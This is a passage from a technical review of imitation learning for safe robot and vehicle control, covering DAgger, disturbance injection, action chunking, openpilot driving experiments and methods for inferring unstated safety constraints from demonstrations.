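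Most recent work also adds penalties. *Apollo World* (2026) gives the same reason as Lu and colleagues: supervised training doesn't directly penalise collisions. Its last training stage penalises the policy for collisions and for leaving too little clearance, and keeps a weaker imitation term so that the driving stays human-like. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the plan of a pretrained model and uses reinforcement learning only to learn corrections to its path and speed. *CRAFT* (2026) reports better closed-loop driving for three models with different designs, with larger gains for the two that were initially weaker.

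Practice through reinforcement learning takes a very large number of steps, and a camera-based policy needs newly rendered images at each one (*OPTED*, 2026). A driving system can also learn from the moments when a human driver takes over. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a driving model succeeded in 70.9% of difficult closed-loop scenarios. Directly imitating human takeovers raised this to 75.3%, and a method that makes more elaborate use of the same takeovers reached 81.6%. In one scenario, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The original model braked at only 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the improved model braked earlier, at 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time.

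None of this has removed the failures. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* collects published results for models that received further training after imitation. Their success rates on Bench2Drive range from 31% to 74%, so even the best fails on about a quarter of the routes. Failures include getting stuck as well as crashing.

*Lao Siji* (2026) examines the collisions that remain after closed-loop training of a version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Over three training runs, the final policy drove into something in front of it 44 times. In left turns it mostly hit oncoming or crossing traffic, and in right turns it mostly hit standing vehicles. The human driver's timing is known for 35 of the 44 collisions, and in 31 of those the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. A car can follow the human's path exactly and still crash if it reaches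 the junction before there is a gap in traffic.

### Plans that end in the right place

Many driving models output a plan, a list of positions for the next few seconds, which a separate controller follows. Training compares each position with where the human driver went. If a model overestimates the car's speed by 1 m/s, its plan is off by 0.5 m after half a second and by 3 m after three seconds. With squared errors, the later position contributes 36 times as much to the loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that this emphasis on later positions leaves the middle of the plan comparatively neglected.

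A plan can end in a free spot and still pass through another vehicle on the way there. The plans of VaVAM, a camera-based model tested in the HUGSIM simulator, were checked against the later positions of other vehicles in the same run. The car would have overlapped another vehicle in 1.2% of plans at the first planned position, 8.2% at 2.5 seconds, and 3.5% at the endpoint.

The car carries out only the beginning of each plan before the model makes a new one, so most of the overlaps counted in the 8.2% never happen, and the figure should not be read as a collision rate. The low figure at the start is unsurprising, since the first position is close to where the car already is.

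Zhang and colleagues' smoothing step repairs the plans without retraining the model. It keeps the endpoint and the car's last few actual positions fixed, and moves the positions in between to avoid very sharp turns and sudden changes of speed and direction, while staying near the original plan. In one set of scenes, 44% of VaVAM's planned positions broke the simulator's limits on acceleration, jerk or turning before the repair, and almost none did afterward. The controller also hit its limit on how fast it could turn the steering less often, in 12.9% of steps, down from 20.1%.

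Over all 185 test scenes, VaVAM's driving score rose from 18.1 to 31.0. The components of the score show where the gain came from:

| Component, out of 100 | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 40.9 | 45.2 |
| No collision | 52 | 54 |
| No imminent collision | 38 | 46 |
| Comfort | 14 | 97 |

Most of the improvement is in comfort. One part of the HUGSIM score combines comfort with imminent collisions. Under HUGSIM's weights, the rise in comfort adds about 24 points to that part, and the rise in the imminent-collision component adds about 6. The separate collision component hardly changed. For three of the other four models tested in HUGSIM, the collision component got worse while the overall score rose. The largest drop was for a model called LTF, from 44 to 38, while its overall score rose from 17.9 to 20.7.

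The repair can reduce collisions as well as make the ride smoother. In NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, which has no comfort score, it reduced the share of scenes in which VaVAM caused a collision from 18.0% to 15.2%, although departures from the road rose slightly, from 28.0% to 29.7%. A second model, DiffusionDrive, improved on both measures.

So the experiment is good evidence that VaVAM drove badly partly because its plans were hard to follow, but much weaker evidence about collisions. If the overlaps in the middle of the plans had been the main cause of crashes, and smoothing had removed them, the collision component should have risen by much more than two points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for other vehicles and cannot add a stop that the model didn't plan. Consistent with this, the score rose by 36 points in the easy scenes but by only one to three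 points in the two hardest groups, where other vehicles may try to hit the car.

VaVAM's plans had been closer to the human's path in collision episodes than in completed ones. Displacement error was also a poor guide to the repair's effect on another model, UniAD. UniAD's plans moved about 3 cm further from the human's path after the repair, but its driving score on scenes built from nuScenes rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

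A method that does check for other vehicles reduces collisions more. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, also leave the trained model unchanged. Their system generates several variations of its plan, rejects any that would bring the car too close to the predicted position of another road user, and picks the best of the rest. It also uses a forward radar to limit the car's speed. With the planner VAD, collisions on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive fell from 117 to 97, even though the car drove further. Collisions per kilometre fell from 8.2 to 5.6.

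Hu and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed on 36 of the routes. Without the check for other road users, the car completed 74% of the route on average instead of 75%, but it had 17 collisions instead of 10. Removing the term that rewards progress cut collisions to two, but the car finished only 15 routes instead of 22. Some of that drop in collisions came from cars that stalled before they reached the dangerous part of the route.

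## Do more or better demonstrations make the copy safe?

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help at all. In the racing game, extra laps by the human driver didn't stop the kart from falling off the track. Ross and colleagues explain that the laps were nearly identical, so they contained hardly any examples of getting back from the edge. The same thing happened in a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the copy had no example of what to do when it was right up against one, and it often stayed stuck there.

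To record recoveries, engineers can either let the copy make mistakes and ask the expert about them, or push the expert off course.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, asks the expert what to do in the states that the copy reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first copy on the recording.
2. The copy performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For each state the copy reached, the expert gives the action it would have taken there.
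4. Engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data, train a new copy on the whole set and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, they keep the copy that did best in validation.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the copies satisfies

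$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_E)+u\,T\,\varepsilon+C$$

Here J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps, $\pi_E$ is the expert, and C is a constant that doesn't grow with T. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. The error rate ε is now the lowest that any single policy of the chosen type can achieve on the states reached during training.

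The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. Near a wall, u can be as large as T, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is then no better than cloning's. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The kart's linear formula has such a loss, but deep networks generally don't.

Step 2 is the dangerous step because an unfinished policy has to drive. The game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, but a real vehicle gets no such reset. One precaution is to let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds. In Super Mario, halving the expert's share each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the copy acted alone from the second round on. Mehta and colleagues describe another, in which a robot trains several clones and asks for help when they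 disagree. But clones trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake.

The expert also has to choose good actions in situations it would never get into itself. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, tried DAgger on a simulated racing car with a scripted expert that steers toward the nearest of a list of waypoints. The expert's actions are reasonable close to the racing line but far too aggressive elsewhere. The resulting policies did worse than those trained by plain behavior cloning.

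### Pushing the expert toward danger

Disturbance injection lets the expert keep driving but adds an error to its actions. The vehicle carries out the altered action, while the recording keeps the one the expert chose. If the error cancels the expert's braking for the first 0.15 seconds of the approach, the car is still moving at 10 m/s when it is 10.5 m from the wall. An attentive expert then brakes at the full 5 m/s² and stops half a metre short, so the recording includes the response that the clone lacked. If the error lasts 0.25 seconds, the car gets to 9.5 m from the wall, inside the backward reachable tube. The expert then hits the wall too, and the recording contains a crash.

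*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) makes the error as dangerous as possible for its size. It first computes a value for every state, which measures how close the robot will come to the failure set if it avoids the set as well as it can under the worst possible disturbance. If the value is zero or less, the state is in the tube. During a demonstration, the method applies the disturbance that lowers this value fastest, such as weaker braking before a wall or a turn toward an obstacle. It sets the disturbance's maximum size at random at each step, so the expert doesn't always face the strongest one.

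The pushes also change how much each error counts in training. In the door-post example, the copy that was 10 cm off next to the post had a lower mean squared error than the safer copy because only 1% of the states were next to the post. If the pushes raise that share to 5%, the first copy's error becomes 5.95 cm², compared with 2.25 cm² for the safer copy, so training favours the safer copy.

In a simulated test, a wheeled robot had to steer around obstacles to a goal. With disturbances of up to 20% of the steering range, the trained policy collided in 19% of runs, and with disturbances of up to 60%, it collided in 7%. The runs without a collision scored about 6% worse on the expert's measure, which penalises distance from the goal and steering effort. Adding various kinds of random noise in the same way did not make the robot safer.

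The method was harder to tune for an aircraft taxiing down a runway, where the expert knew the aircraft's exact position and the copy had only a camera on the wing. The copy left the runway in 66% of runs with the weakest disturbance, 63% when the disturbance was three times as strong, and 11% when it was five times as strong.

Ciftci and colleagues then had a person fly a small quadrotor between cylinders with a game controller. The plain clone collided in 11 of 20 test flights, and the policy trained with disturbances collided in none, although half the flights used layouts that were not in the training data. With only 20 flights, the second policy's true collision rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

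Computing the value for every state becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables. Qiu and colleagues replace this computation with a search in a simulator, which tries hundreds of action sequences at each step and picks those that stay farthest from obstacles. The disturbance then pushes in the opposite direction to the one these sequences steer. For a simulated four-legged robot, raising the limit on the disturbance from 30% to 70% of the control range reduced collisions from 37% to 19%. GAIL, the adversarial method, had a similar collision rate with few demonstrations, but its robots often circled an obstacle without reaching the goal. With more demonstrations, they took more direct routes but collided more often.

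On a racetrack that none of the policies had seen, the simulated car averaged 68 m before a collision or the end of the lap. It averaged 26 m with a plain clone and 43 to 49 m with clones trained with random noise, so undirected noise did help in this test.

On a real quadrotor, the policy trained with disturbances succeeded in 9 of 12 flights, compared with 3 of 12 for the clone. Qiu and colleagues noticed that the clone repeatedly backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backward, even when a clear way forward opened up. Its training data contained very little backward flight. The policy trained with disturbances backed up, turned and flew through the opening. But it still failed in a quarter of its flights, which is a lot for anything that flies near people.

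Both methods use disturbances that push the robot toward danger, so engineers must specify the failure set. They must also supply either a model of the robot's dynamics or a simulator. The engineers therefore have to write down a safety constraint, even though the learner never receives one.

### When cloning provably works

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, an ordinary clone's error in use grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

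"Spread out" here means that, at each step after the first, nearly all of the expert's states lie well inside a convex region (one without holes or dents), and their density changes gradually across it. The bound also requires both policies to be smooth and the expert to recover from small pushes. It includes the square root of the probability that the expert is near the region's edge or outside it. If that probability is 1%, this term is 0.1, and recording the same expert for longer doesn't shrink it.

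The convexity condition limits the theorem's usefulness for navigation. If at the same moment some demonstrations are to the left of a pillar and others are to the right, any convex region that contains both also contains the pillar, where the expert never goes. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee.

Random noise can spread out the demonstrations. In 2025 work on behaviour cloning, Zhang and colleagues prove that adding it to the expert's actions is enough to prevent errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable without control. The noise doesn't have to target particular directions, because it moves the system most in the directions in which errors also grow most. The recording must keep the expert's actions without the noise, and some of the demonstrations should have no noise at all. The proof again assumes smoothness. On simulated running robots, this method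 did about as well as DAgger without ever letting a partly trained policy act.

The theorem only limits how far the copy strays from the expert's path, and a collision also depends on what is next to the path. The theorem and Ciftci and colleagues' finding that random noise left the collision rate unchanged can therefore both hold.

If nobody can collect more data, changing the training loss can supply some of the missing responses. Mehta and colleagues use a model of the robot to add a penalty wherever a small deviation from a demonstrated state would grow. This steers the robot back toward demonstrated states. If the penalty is too strong, the robot may stay at one of those states instead of completing the task.

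### Committing to several actions

Action chunking needs no new data either. The policy observes the state once, chooses a sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing again. This can stop errors from compounding, even though the policy can't react to hazards during the sequence.

Systems A and B from earlier show how planning several actions at a time can limit errors. Suppose a copy in system A has wrongly learned B's response. If it measures the state at every step, it multiplies an error in p by 2.3 each time, so 1 mm becomes more than 1 m after nine steps. If it instead plans 20 actions at a time, using B as its model of the system, it makes the wrong correction only once per plan. The model predicts that p will be zero from then on, so the copy adds no further correction. The error grows to about 3.1 mm by the fourth step, then the system's own stability shrinks it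 to 0.4 mm by the end of the chunk. A ten-step chunk would be too short, because the error would still be 1.8 mm, larger than the original 1 mm, when the copy makes its next wrong correction.

Zhang and colleagues prove in general that if a system is stable without control and the action chunks are long enough, the copy's total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a fixed multiple of its imitation error, however long the run. The policy also has to be stable in the model it plans with, but that model doesn't have to be accurate. Predicting a long sequence of actions doesn't help if the robot replans at every step.

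A robot arm whose motors hold a commanded position meets the stability condition, but a car with its steering held straight does not, because if it points one degree to the side at 10 m/s, it drifts another 17 cm off course every second. Chunking may still work if the chunk is a planned path and a separate controller keeps the car on it. This may partly explain why Yadav and Meisen's ordinary driving model collided less often in Frankfurt when it followed one plan for six seconds than when it replanned every half second. On a simulated running robot that is unstable without control, chunking made performance far worse.

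Even in a stable system, chunking delays the controller's reactions, a drawback the theorem doesn't cover. At ten steps a second, a controller executing a 20-step chunk goes two seconds without reacting to anything, including a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### Corrections and longer imitation in openpilot

*Lao Siji*, the openpilot study, tests several kinds of data on the same driving system. The researchers kept openpilot's image-processing network fixed and trained about 5% of the parameters. They began with recorded human driving, including 70,000 frames in which they shifted the car's position or heading slightly. They then ran five rounds of DAgger in simulators. In most rounds, the expert was a program with map access that computed a smooth path from wherever the car was back to its place in the lane.

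They tested the results on 433 other scenes in AlpaSim and counted those that scored zero:

| Model | Left the road or route | Hit something in front | Other failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After training on human driving | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After the DAgger rounds | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |

DAgger removed most of the remaining steering failures but none of the front collisions. Front collisions stayed between 12 and 18 in every training variant the researchers tried. They rose to 76 when the researchers switched off a hand-written rule that limits the car's speed according to the vehicle ahead. The corrections came from a program that never commanded the car to slow down, so these results don't show that corrections can't teach braking.

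Training for longer on human driving gave the best displacement error among comparable versions, so an open-loop test would have favored it. Four variants, including this one, relied more on the human recordings without a clear change in overall closed-loop score. Each added between 3 and 18 failures that were the car's fault, and the longer training added the most. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparisons used earlier versions of the model, mostly with a single training run each.

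Two related results are firmer. Directly imitating the human recordings of the simulator's training scenes lowered the score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing a block of extra imitation data raised it by 0.033. *Lao Siji* attributes this to the policy reaching states the human never visited, where the recording shows what someone did in a different position, at a different time and with traffic at a different stage.

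### Demonstrators who break the rules

All of these methods treat the expert's action as correct. DAgger bounds the copy's performance relative to the expert's, so if the expert breaks a constraint 20 times per run, the guarantee allows the copy at least 20 violations. More rounds of DAgger only train the copy to repeat those violations from more starting points.

Some human demonstrations are unsafe. A clone trained on the five other drivers who passed the school bus in Austin would have learned to drive past it. In *Lao Siji*, the correcting program preserves the human driver's position within the lane, which occasionally puts the car over a lane line. The researchers penalised this in one round that had no correcting program, but they judged that using both the penalty and the program would make the policy too rigid.

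Learning from a mix of demonstrators can produce a copy that breaks a limit more often than they did. Suppose four out of five drivers pass a spot at the limit of 30 mph and the fifth at 40. If the network's input doesn't distinguish the drivers, a network trained with squared error learns their average speed, so it drives at 32 mph and breaks the limit every time. A network that learns to reproduce the mix of speeds would speed on one trip in five.

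Engineers can delete violations from the demonstrations, but only if they have a rule that a computer or a person can check against the recordings. Deleting every line crossing would also remove those where a driver was getting around a fallen branch. Even when the demonstrations contain no violations, the copy can still commit them, as Cao and Borrelli's racing networks did.

Better data therefore help correct drift, provided that someone can record how to recover from it without damaging the robot. They help much less with a car that enters a junction too early, unless the corrections cover speed as well as steering. A policy trained on better data also still copies the expert's own safety violations.

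## Can unstated constraints be recovered from demonstrations?

A cloned policy does not record what the expert was avoiding. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer these unstated constraints from the behaviour of an expert who obeys them. If this works, engineers could enforce the constraints on routes that nobody has demonstrated.

### Avoided, or just never visited

In the corridor with the wet floor, the expert never drives onto the patch. It also never enters a storeroom off the corridor, because it has no errand there. Only the patch is forbidden, but the recordings contain no data from either place.

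To tell whether the expert avoided a place because it was forbidden or simply had no reason to go there, the learner has to know what the expert was trying to achieve. Suppose it knows that the expert wants to reach the far end quickly. The straight route takes 10 seconds and the expert's takes 11, presumably because something on the straight route was off limits. Entering the storeroom would have gained nothing, so the expert's staying out doesn't show whether entering was allowed. Most methods therefore assume a known reward and look for behaviour that would have earned more than the expert's. If the assumed reward is wrong, the inference will be wrong too. For example, if the expert kept to the wall because the light was better there, the learner would infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

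Even with the right reward, many constraints explain the same route. One forbids the whole wet patch, from 4 m to 6 m. Another forbids only two thin lines across the floor, at 4 m and 6 m, each with a gap at the dry strip. The expert's route is the shortest permitted one under either constraint. A robot that had learned only the two lines would make this trip correctly, but if it were then sent to a power socket on the opposite wall at 5 m, it would turn off the dry strip and drive onto the wet floor. At the other extreme, a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do fits the recordings just as well, but it would never allow the robot into the storeroom.

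Papadopoulos and Vouros explain that methods for recovering constraints from demonstrations look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations likely. Searching every combination is intractable, so researchers use approximations. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) call inferring a cost "inherently ill-posed" because more than one cost function fits the demonstrations.

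### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues published an influential version of inverse constraint learning in 2023. As Qadri and colleagues describe it, the method is a game with two alternating moves:

1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as possible without breaking the current constraint. At the start, nothing is forbidden.
2. Choose a new constraint that penalises these policies as much as possible and the expert as little as possible.

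With K tasks, the second move picks the constraint function c that maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi_k^{E},c)\Big]$$

where $J(\pi,c)$ is the total penalty that policy π collects in a run, $\pi_k$ is the learner's policy for task k and $\pi_k^{E}$ is the expert's. The method averages the learner's part over the policies from all rounds so far.

In the corridor, the robot first drives straight across the patch, and the second move forbids the middle of it. The robot then passes just to one side of the middle, so the constraint grows to cover that route too. The middle stays forbidden because the average still includes the first policy. The game ends when the robot's best remaining route is the dry strip, where any further penalty would also apply to the expert.

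The second step is similar to what the discriminator does in GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, but here the policy keeps its own reward and the learned function only rules out certain behaviors.

Demonstrations of several tasks make the constraint less ambiguous if the same constraint applies to all of them. One delivery to the storeroom shows that the storeroom is allowed. Trips that start on the dry strip at 5 m and end on the far side of the corridor show that the patch's long edge is forbidden too, which rules out the two thin lines. The learner gets no direct evidence about the centre of the patch, but a robot that stays off all the edges can't get there anyway.

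This takes a lot of computation, because every round involves training a policy by reinforcement learning for each task. Qadri and colleagues stopped at about 200 tasks for that reason. The policy also has to take the forbidden shortcuts before the constraint can rule them out, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator.

### States that are already lost

Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the game finds the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set alone. If the failure set is the positions of the trees in a forest, the tube also contains every state from which hitting a tree is inevitable.

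The first part of the argument requires few assumptions. An expert who never hits the wall never enters the tube, because anyone who enters it eventually hits the wall. So "avoid the wall" and "avoid the tube" permit the same successful policies, and safe demonstrations cannot show which constraint the expert had in mind.

The second part concerns a single round of the game. The learner starts with no constraint. Its objective includes a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state at least occasionally. An ideal classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's then computes

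$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits state s. Take the car that needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the learner spends 0.3% of its time at 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, and the expert 0.1%, the value there is log 3, or about 1.1. At 8 m and the same speed the expert's share is zero, because no safe driver is ever there, and the value is infinite. The states with infinite values are the learned constraint.

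For these states to be exactly the tube, the expert must visit every state outside it. The proof ensures this by assuming that the expert gets the same bonus for randomness, but a real driver doesn't explore like that. The driver in the earlier example always starts braking 12 m from the wall, so is never at 11 m and 10 m/s. The formula gives infinity for that state too, although the car could still stop from there. With such a driver, the learned constraint consists of the tube plus every safe state the driver didn't happen to visit, which is the same problem as in the storeroom. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, but note that with many tasks, the demonstrations only need to cover the safe states together.

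They tested the result on a simulated vehicle that steers around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushes it. One version could change its speed and heading quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. For each version, they ran the game on about 200 expert demonstrations and compared the learned constraint with a tube computed on a grid of eight million states. The learned sets looked much like the computed tubes, and the less agile vehicle had the larger set. They attribute the remaining errors to places the experts rarely visited.

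The test also suggests why earlier researchers thought they were recovering the failure set. They mostly used agile robots. If a robot can stop almost instantly, its tube is hardly bigger than the obstacle.

### Using the constraint on another vehicle

The tube depends on the vehicle, so a learned constraint does too. Suppose engineers take the constraint learned from the car that stops in 10 m and install it in a loaded van that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 20 m to stop. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the wall, the van satisfies the constraint but hits the wall at 5 m/s even under full braking.

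The constraint is too weak as a test of individual states, but it can still be useful in planning. If engineers train a new policy for the van and require its whole trajectory to stay out of the car's tube, the van has to start braking at 20 m. If it braked later, it would enter the forbidden states on its way to the wall. Qadri and colleagues show in general that a constraint from a vehicle agile enough for its tube to equal the failure set can be reused in this way without loss. They warn that a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle could make a less agile one too cautious. That doesn't happen with the van, because the car can stop from any state where the van can, so the car's tube never excludes a state that is safe for the van.

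A constraint learned from the van is stricter than the car needs. It forbids being at 15 m and 10 m/s, where the car still has 5 m to spare, so the car would have to slow down as early as the van. If a task started the car in that state, no policy could satisfy the constraint.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. The result should be closer to the failure set, though they have not tested this. In the wall example, the overlap is the tube of whichever vehicle brakes hardest, so adding more vans would not bring it any closer to the failure set.

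### Forty human demonstrations per task

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested several methods on human demonstrations in February 2026. People used a keyboard to complete four Safety-Gymnasium tasks 40 times each without breaking a constraint. The methods used these recordings and the task reward, but no costs. The researchers trained each method three times per task and measured its average cost and reward over 40 runs after each training.

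Two of the methods infer constraints from demonstrations. ICRL learns a single constraint function, and VICRL learns a probability distribution over possible constraint functions. A version of GAIL imitates the demonstrations without inferring constraints.

The researchers' own method, SafeQIL, doesn't infer a constraint either. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations. In outline, a step with task reward r then earns

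$$\varphi\,r+(1-\varphi)\log\varphi$$

With r = 1, a familiar state (φ = 0.9) earns 0.89 and an unfamiliar one (φ = 0.1) earns −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from valuing a step in an unfamiliar state more highly than a matched step from the demonstrations, so the learner is less likely to pursue a large reward in an unfamiliar state. ICRL multiplies the safety probabilities of all the steps in a run, so it can reject a good run because of a few doubtful steps. Even a run of 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% likely to be safe gets a probability of only 37%. SafeQIL therefore judges each step separately.

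The table gives the average cost of each method, with the reward in brackets.

| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |
| Reward only, no constraint | 49.2 (27.5) | 392.2 (58.8) | 299.3 (19.5) | 245.4 (1.5) |
| GAIL | 44.8 (7.2) | 34.0 (11.9) | 98.2 (0.1) | 88.0 (0.8) |
| VICRL | 63.0 (21.9) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 55.8 (−9.1) |
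| SafeQIL | 34.2 (5.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 57.2 (−0.6) |

On the Goal task, VICRL and the better-tuned version of ICRL (62.6) both had higher costs than a policy trained on reward alone. But VICRL and ICRL use a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the policy in the table, and that algorithm had costs of 57 to 61 on its own. The higher costs therefore don't show that inferring constraints made the robot more dangerous, and the inferred constraints seem to have had almost no effect. A second version of ICRL averaged 42.8, but its cost varied widely between training runs and its reward was slightly negative.

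SafeQIL had the lowest cost on this task, but it did worse than the human demonstrators on both reward and cost. It earned less than half their reward, and its cost was above the customary limit of 25. Its lead over GAIL is uncertain because GAIL's cost had a standard deviation of 18.6 across the three training runs. When the researchers removed the limit on the value of unfamiliar steps, SafeQIL's average cost fell to 29.0, but the cost varied about five times as much.

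Inference worked very well on the Circle task, where VICRL cut the cost of its underlying algorithm from about 409 to 5.5 and earned slightly more reward than the human demonstrators. No other result, for any learner on any task, met the cost limit of 25. The task suits the method because a learner without a constraint spends most of its time outside the boundaries, while the human demonstrators visibly gave up more than half the available reward to stay inside. On the Goal task, cutting through a hazard saves only a few steps, so avoiding one is much weaker evidence of a constraint.

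On the Button and Push tasks, VICRL and SafeQIL cut costs by 76% or more, but both earned negative rewards. A robot that never moves earns about zero on these tasks, so neither method had learned anything useful. Papadopoulos and Vouros say SafeQIL balances safety and performance well on the Button task. That seems too favorable, since SafeQIL's reward was −3.8 and the human demonstrators earned 14.1.

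The earlier *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) also avoids inferring costs, because testing each candidate cost requires training another policy. Its method instead maximises the reward while limiting how far the policy's actions may differ from the expert's in the expert's states. However, this limit gives only the weak guarantee that comes from matching actions.

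### Recordings of unsafe behaviour

A few examples of unsafe behaviour can remove some of the ambiguity. Traffic police, for instance, have plenty of footage of cars running red lights. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) assume that engineers have a small set of runs labelled unsafe and a large unlabelled set of varying safety. All the runs do the task well, and none is labelled with a cost or a reward.

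OSIL trains a network to assign a cost to each step. The only requirement is that an unsafe run N should usually have a higher total cost C than an unlabelled run U. The network's predicted probability that N is the worse of the two is

$$p=\frac{e^{C(N)}}{e^{C(N)}+e^{C(U)}}$$

If the totals are 3 and 1, p is 0.88, and training pushes it closer to 1. Some unlabelled runs are as bad as the labelled ones, so the comparison is sometimes wrong but right on average. OSIL then clones the unlabelled runs while keeping the learned cost low.

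Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on three navigation tasks and three in which a simulated robot must stay under a speed limit. OSIL was about as safe as a method that had access to the true costs and rewards. On the Circle task, its safety declined gradually as they cut the number of unsafe runs from 50 to 5, because fewer runs show fewer kinds of violation. Each label also applies to a whole run, so if all the red-light footage came from night-time, the network could associate the cost with darkness. OSIL's theorem limits how much reward the policy loses compared with the unlabelled runs, but it doesn't bound violations.

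SafeDICE, a 2023 method, uses the same two kinds of data but assumes that every unlabelled run is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe. In Burnwal and colleagues' tests, where many runs were in between, it usually did about as well as cloning the whole unlabelled set. Because the test data violated SafeDICE's central assumption, these results are weak evidence of how it performs when the assumption holds.

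DexDICE instead uses two experts, a safe one that may be slow and a skilled one that may break constraints. A learner that tries to resemble both picks up some of the safe expert's slowness. Seo and colleagues therefore use the safe demonstrations only to decide which state-action pairs are allowed, and within those pairs the policy imitates the skilled expert as closely as it can. In the corridor, the safe expert might drive slowly along the dry strip on most trips and at full speed on a few. Full speed on the strip is then allowed, and the policy can always use it even if it is rare in the recordings. The method only works if the two experts sometimes take the same action in the same state.

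Seo and colleagues find the allowed pairs by training a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from a large unlabelled set. They set its threshold so that it rejects about 1% of the safe expert's pairs.

In tests on 38 simulated tasks with ten demonstrations from each expert, DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 and had the highest return of the safe methods on 19, counting near-ties. A comparison method that matches the safe expert's whole distribution met the limit on 32, but its average return was lower in all three groups of tasks. DexDICE had trouble when it had only two safe demonstrations or when hardly any of the skilled expert's runs were also safe.

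Seo and colleagues also had one operator drive a real wheeled robot around two obstacles with a joystick. DexDICE learned from ten fast runs, ten cautious ones and 94 unlabelled ones. It reached the goal in all ten test runs, in 17 seconds on average, and never came too close to an obstacle. A controller trained to imitate the cautious runs took 36 seconds, reached the goal eight times and was too close to an obstacle in 3.8% of steps. Ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

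DexDICE also comes with a proof that, with high probability, the policy never enters the unsafe region. The conditions are demanding:

- Everything the safe expert might do must really be safe.
- The samples that set the threshold must be independent, whereas consecutive steps of a real run are closely related.
- The classifier's largest error anywhere must be small, and the threshold must reject enough borderline pairs.
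- The policy must never choose a pair outside the estimated safe set.

The policy that runs on the robot breaks the last condition because it picks actions at random from a bell curve, which gives every action some chance of being picked. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Moving each action to the nearest allowed one greatly reduces the problem, but in some states the robot may have no allowed action left. The proof also defines the unsafe region as everything in the data that the safe expert wouldn't do, so the storeroom is unsafe by definition.

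### Barrier functions from demonstrations

A control barrier function, which tests whether each action keeps a system in the safe set, is difficult to find by hand, so several groups have tried to learn one from demonstrations. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, were the first to do this with a proof of safety, as far as they knew. Their method has three steps:

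1. Draw a small ball around every recorded state. Together the balls form the region where the function has to work.
2. Generate artificial points in a thin layer just outside this region, and treat them as unsafe.
3. Fit a function that is clearly positive at recorded states away from the edge and clearly negative at the artificial points. At every recorded state, the expert's own action must also pass the barrier test.

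The proof extends these conditions from the points to the space between them by limiting how fast the function can change. Suppose the function changes by at most 2 per metre and is −0.1 or lower at every artificial point. If every place in the layer is within 4 cm of such a point, the function is at most −0.1 + 0.08 = −0.02 throughout the layer, which therefore counts as unsafe. If some places were 6 cm from the nearest point, the bound there would be +0.02 and the proof would fail.

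The same reasoning applies inside the region, so the recorded states have to be close together. Covering a range of 1 m in two state variables to within 4 cm along each axis takes 13 × 13 = 169 states. For six variables on a similar scale, as in a simple drone model, it takes 13⁶, or about 4.8 million. The proof also needs an accurate model of the dynamics, and the balls around the recorded states must contain only safe states. Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions for a problem with two state variables. For neural networks, the only general way they knew to bound one of the required rates of change was sampling, which can miss the worst case.

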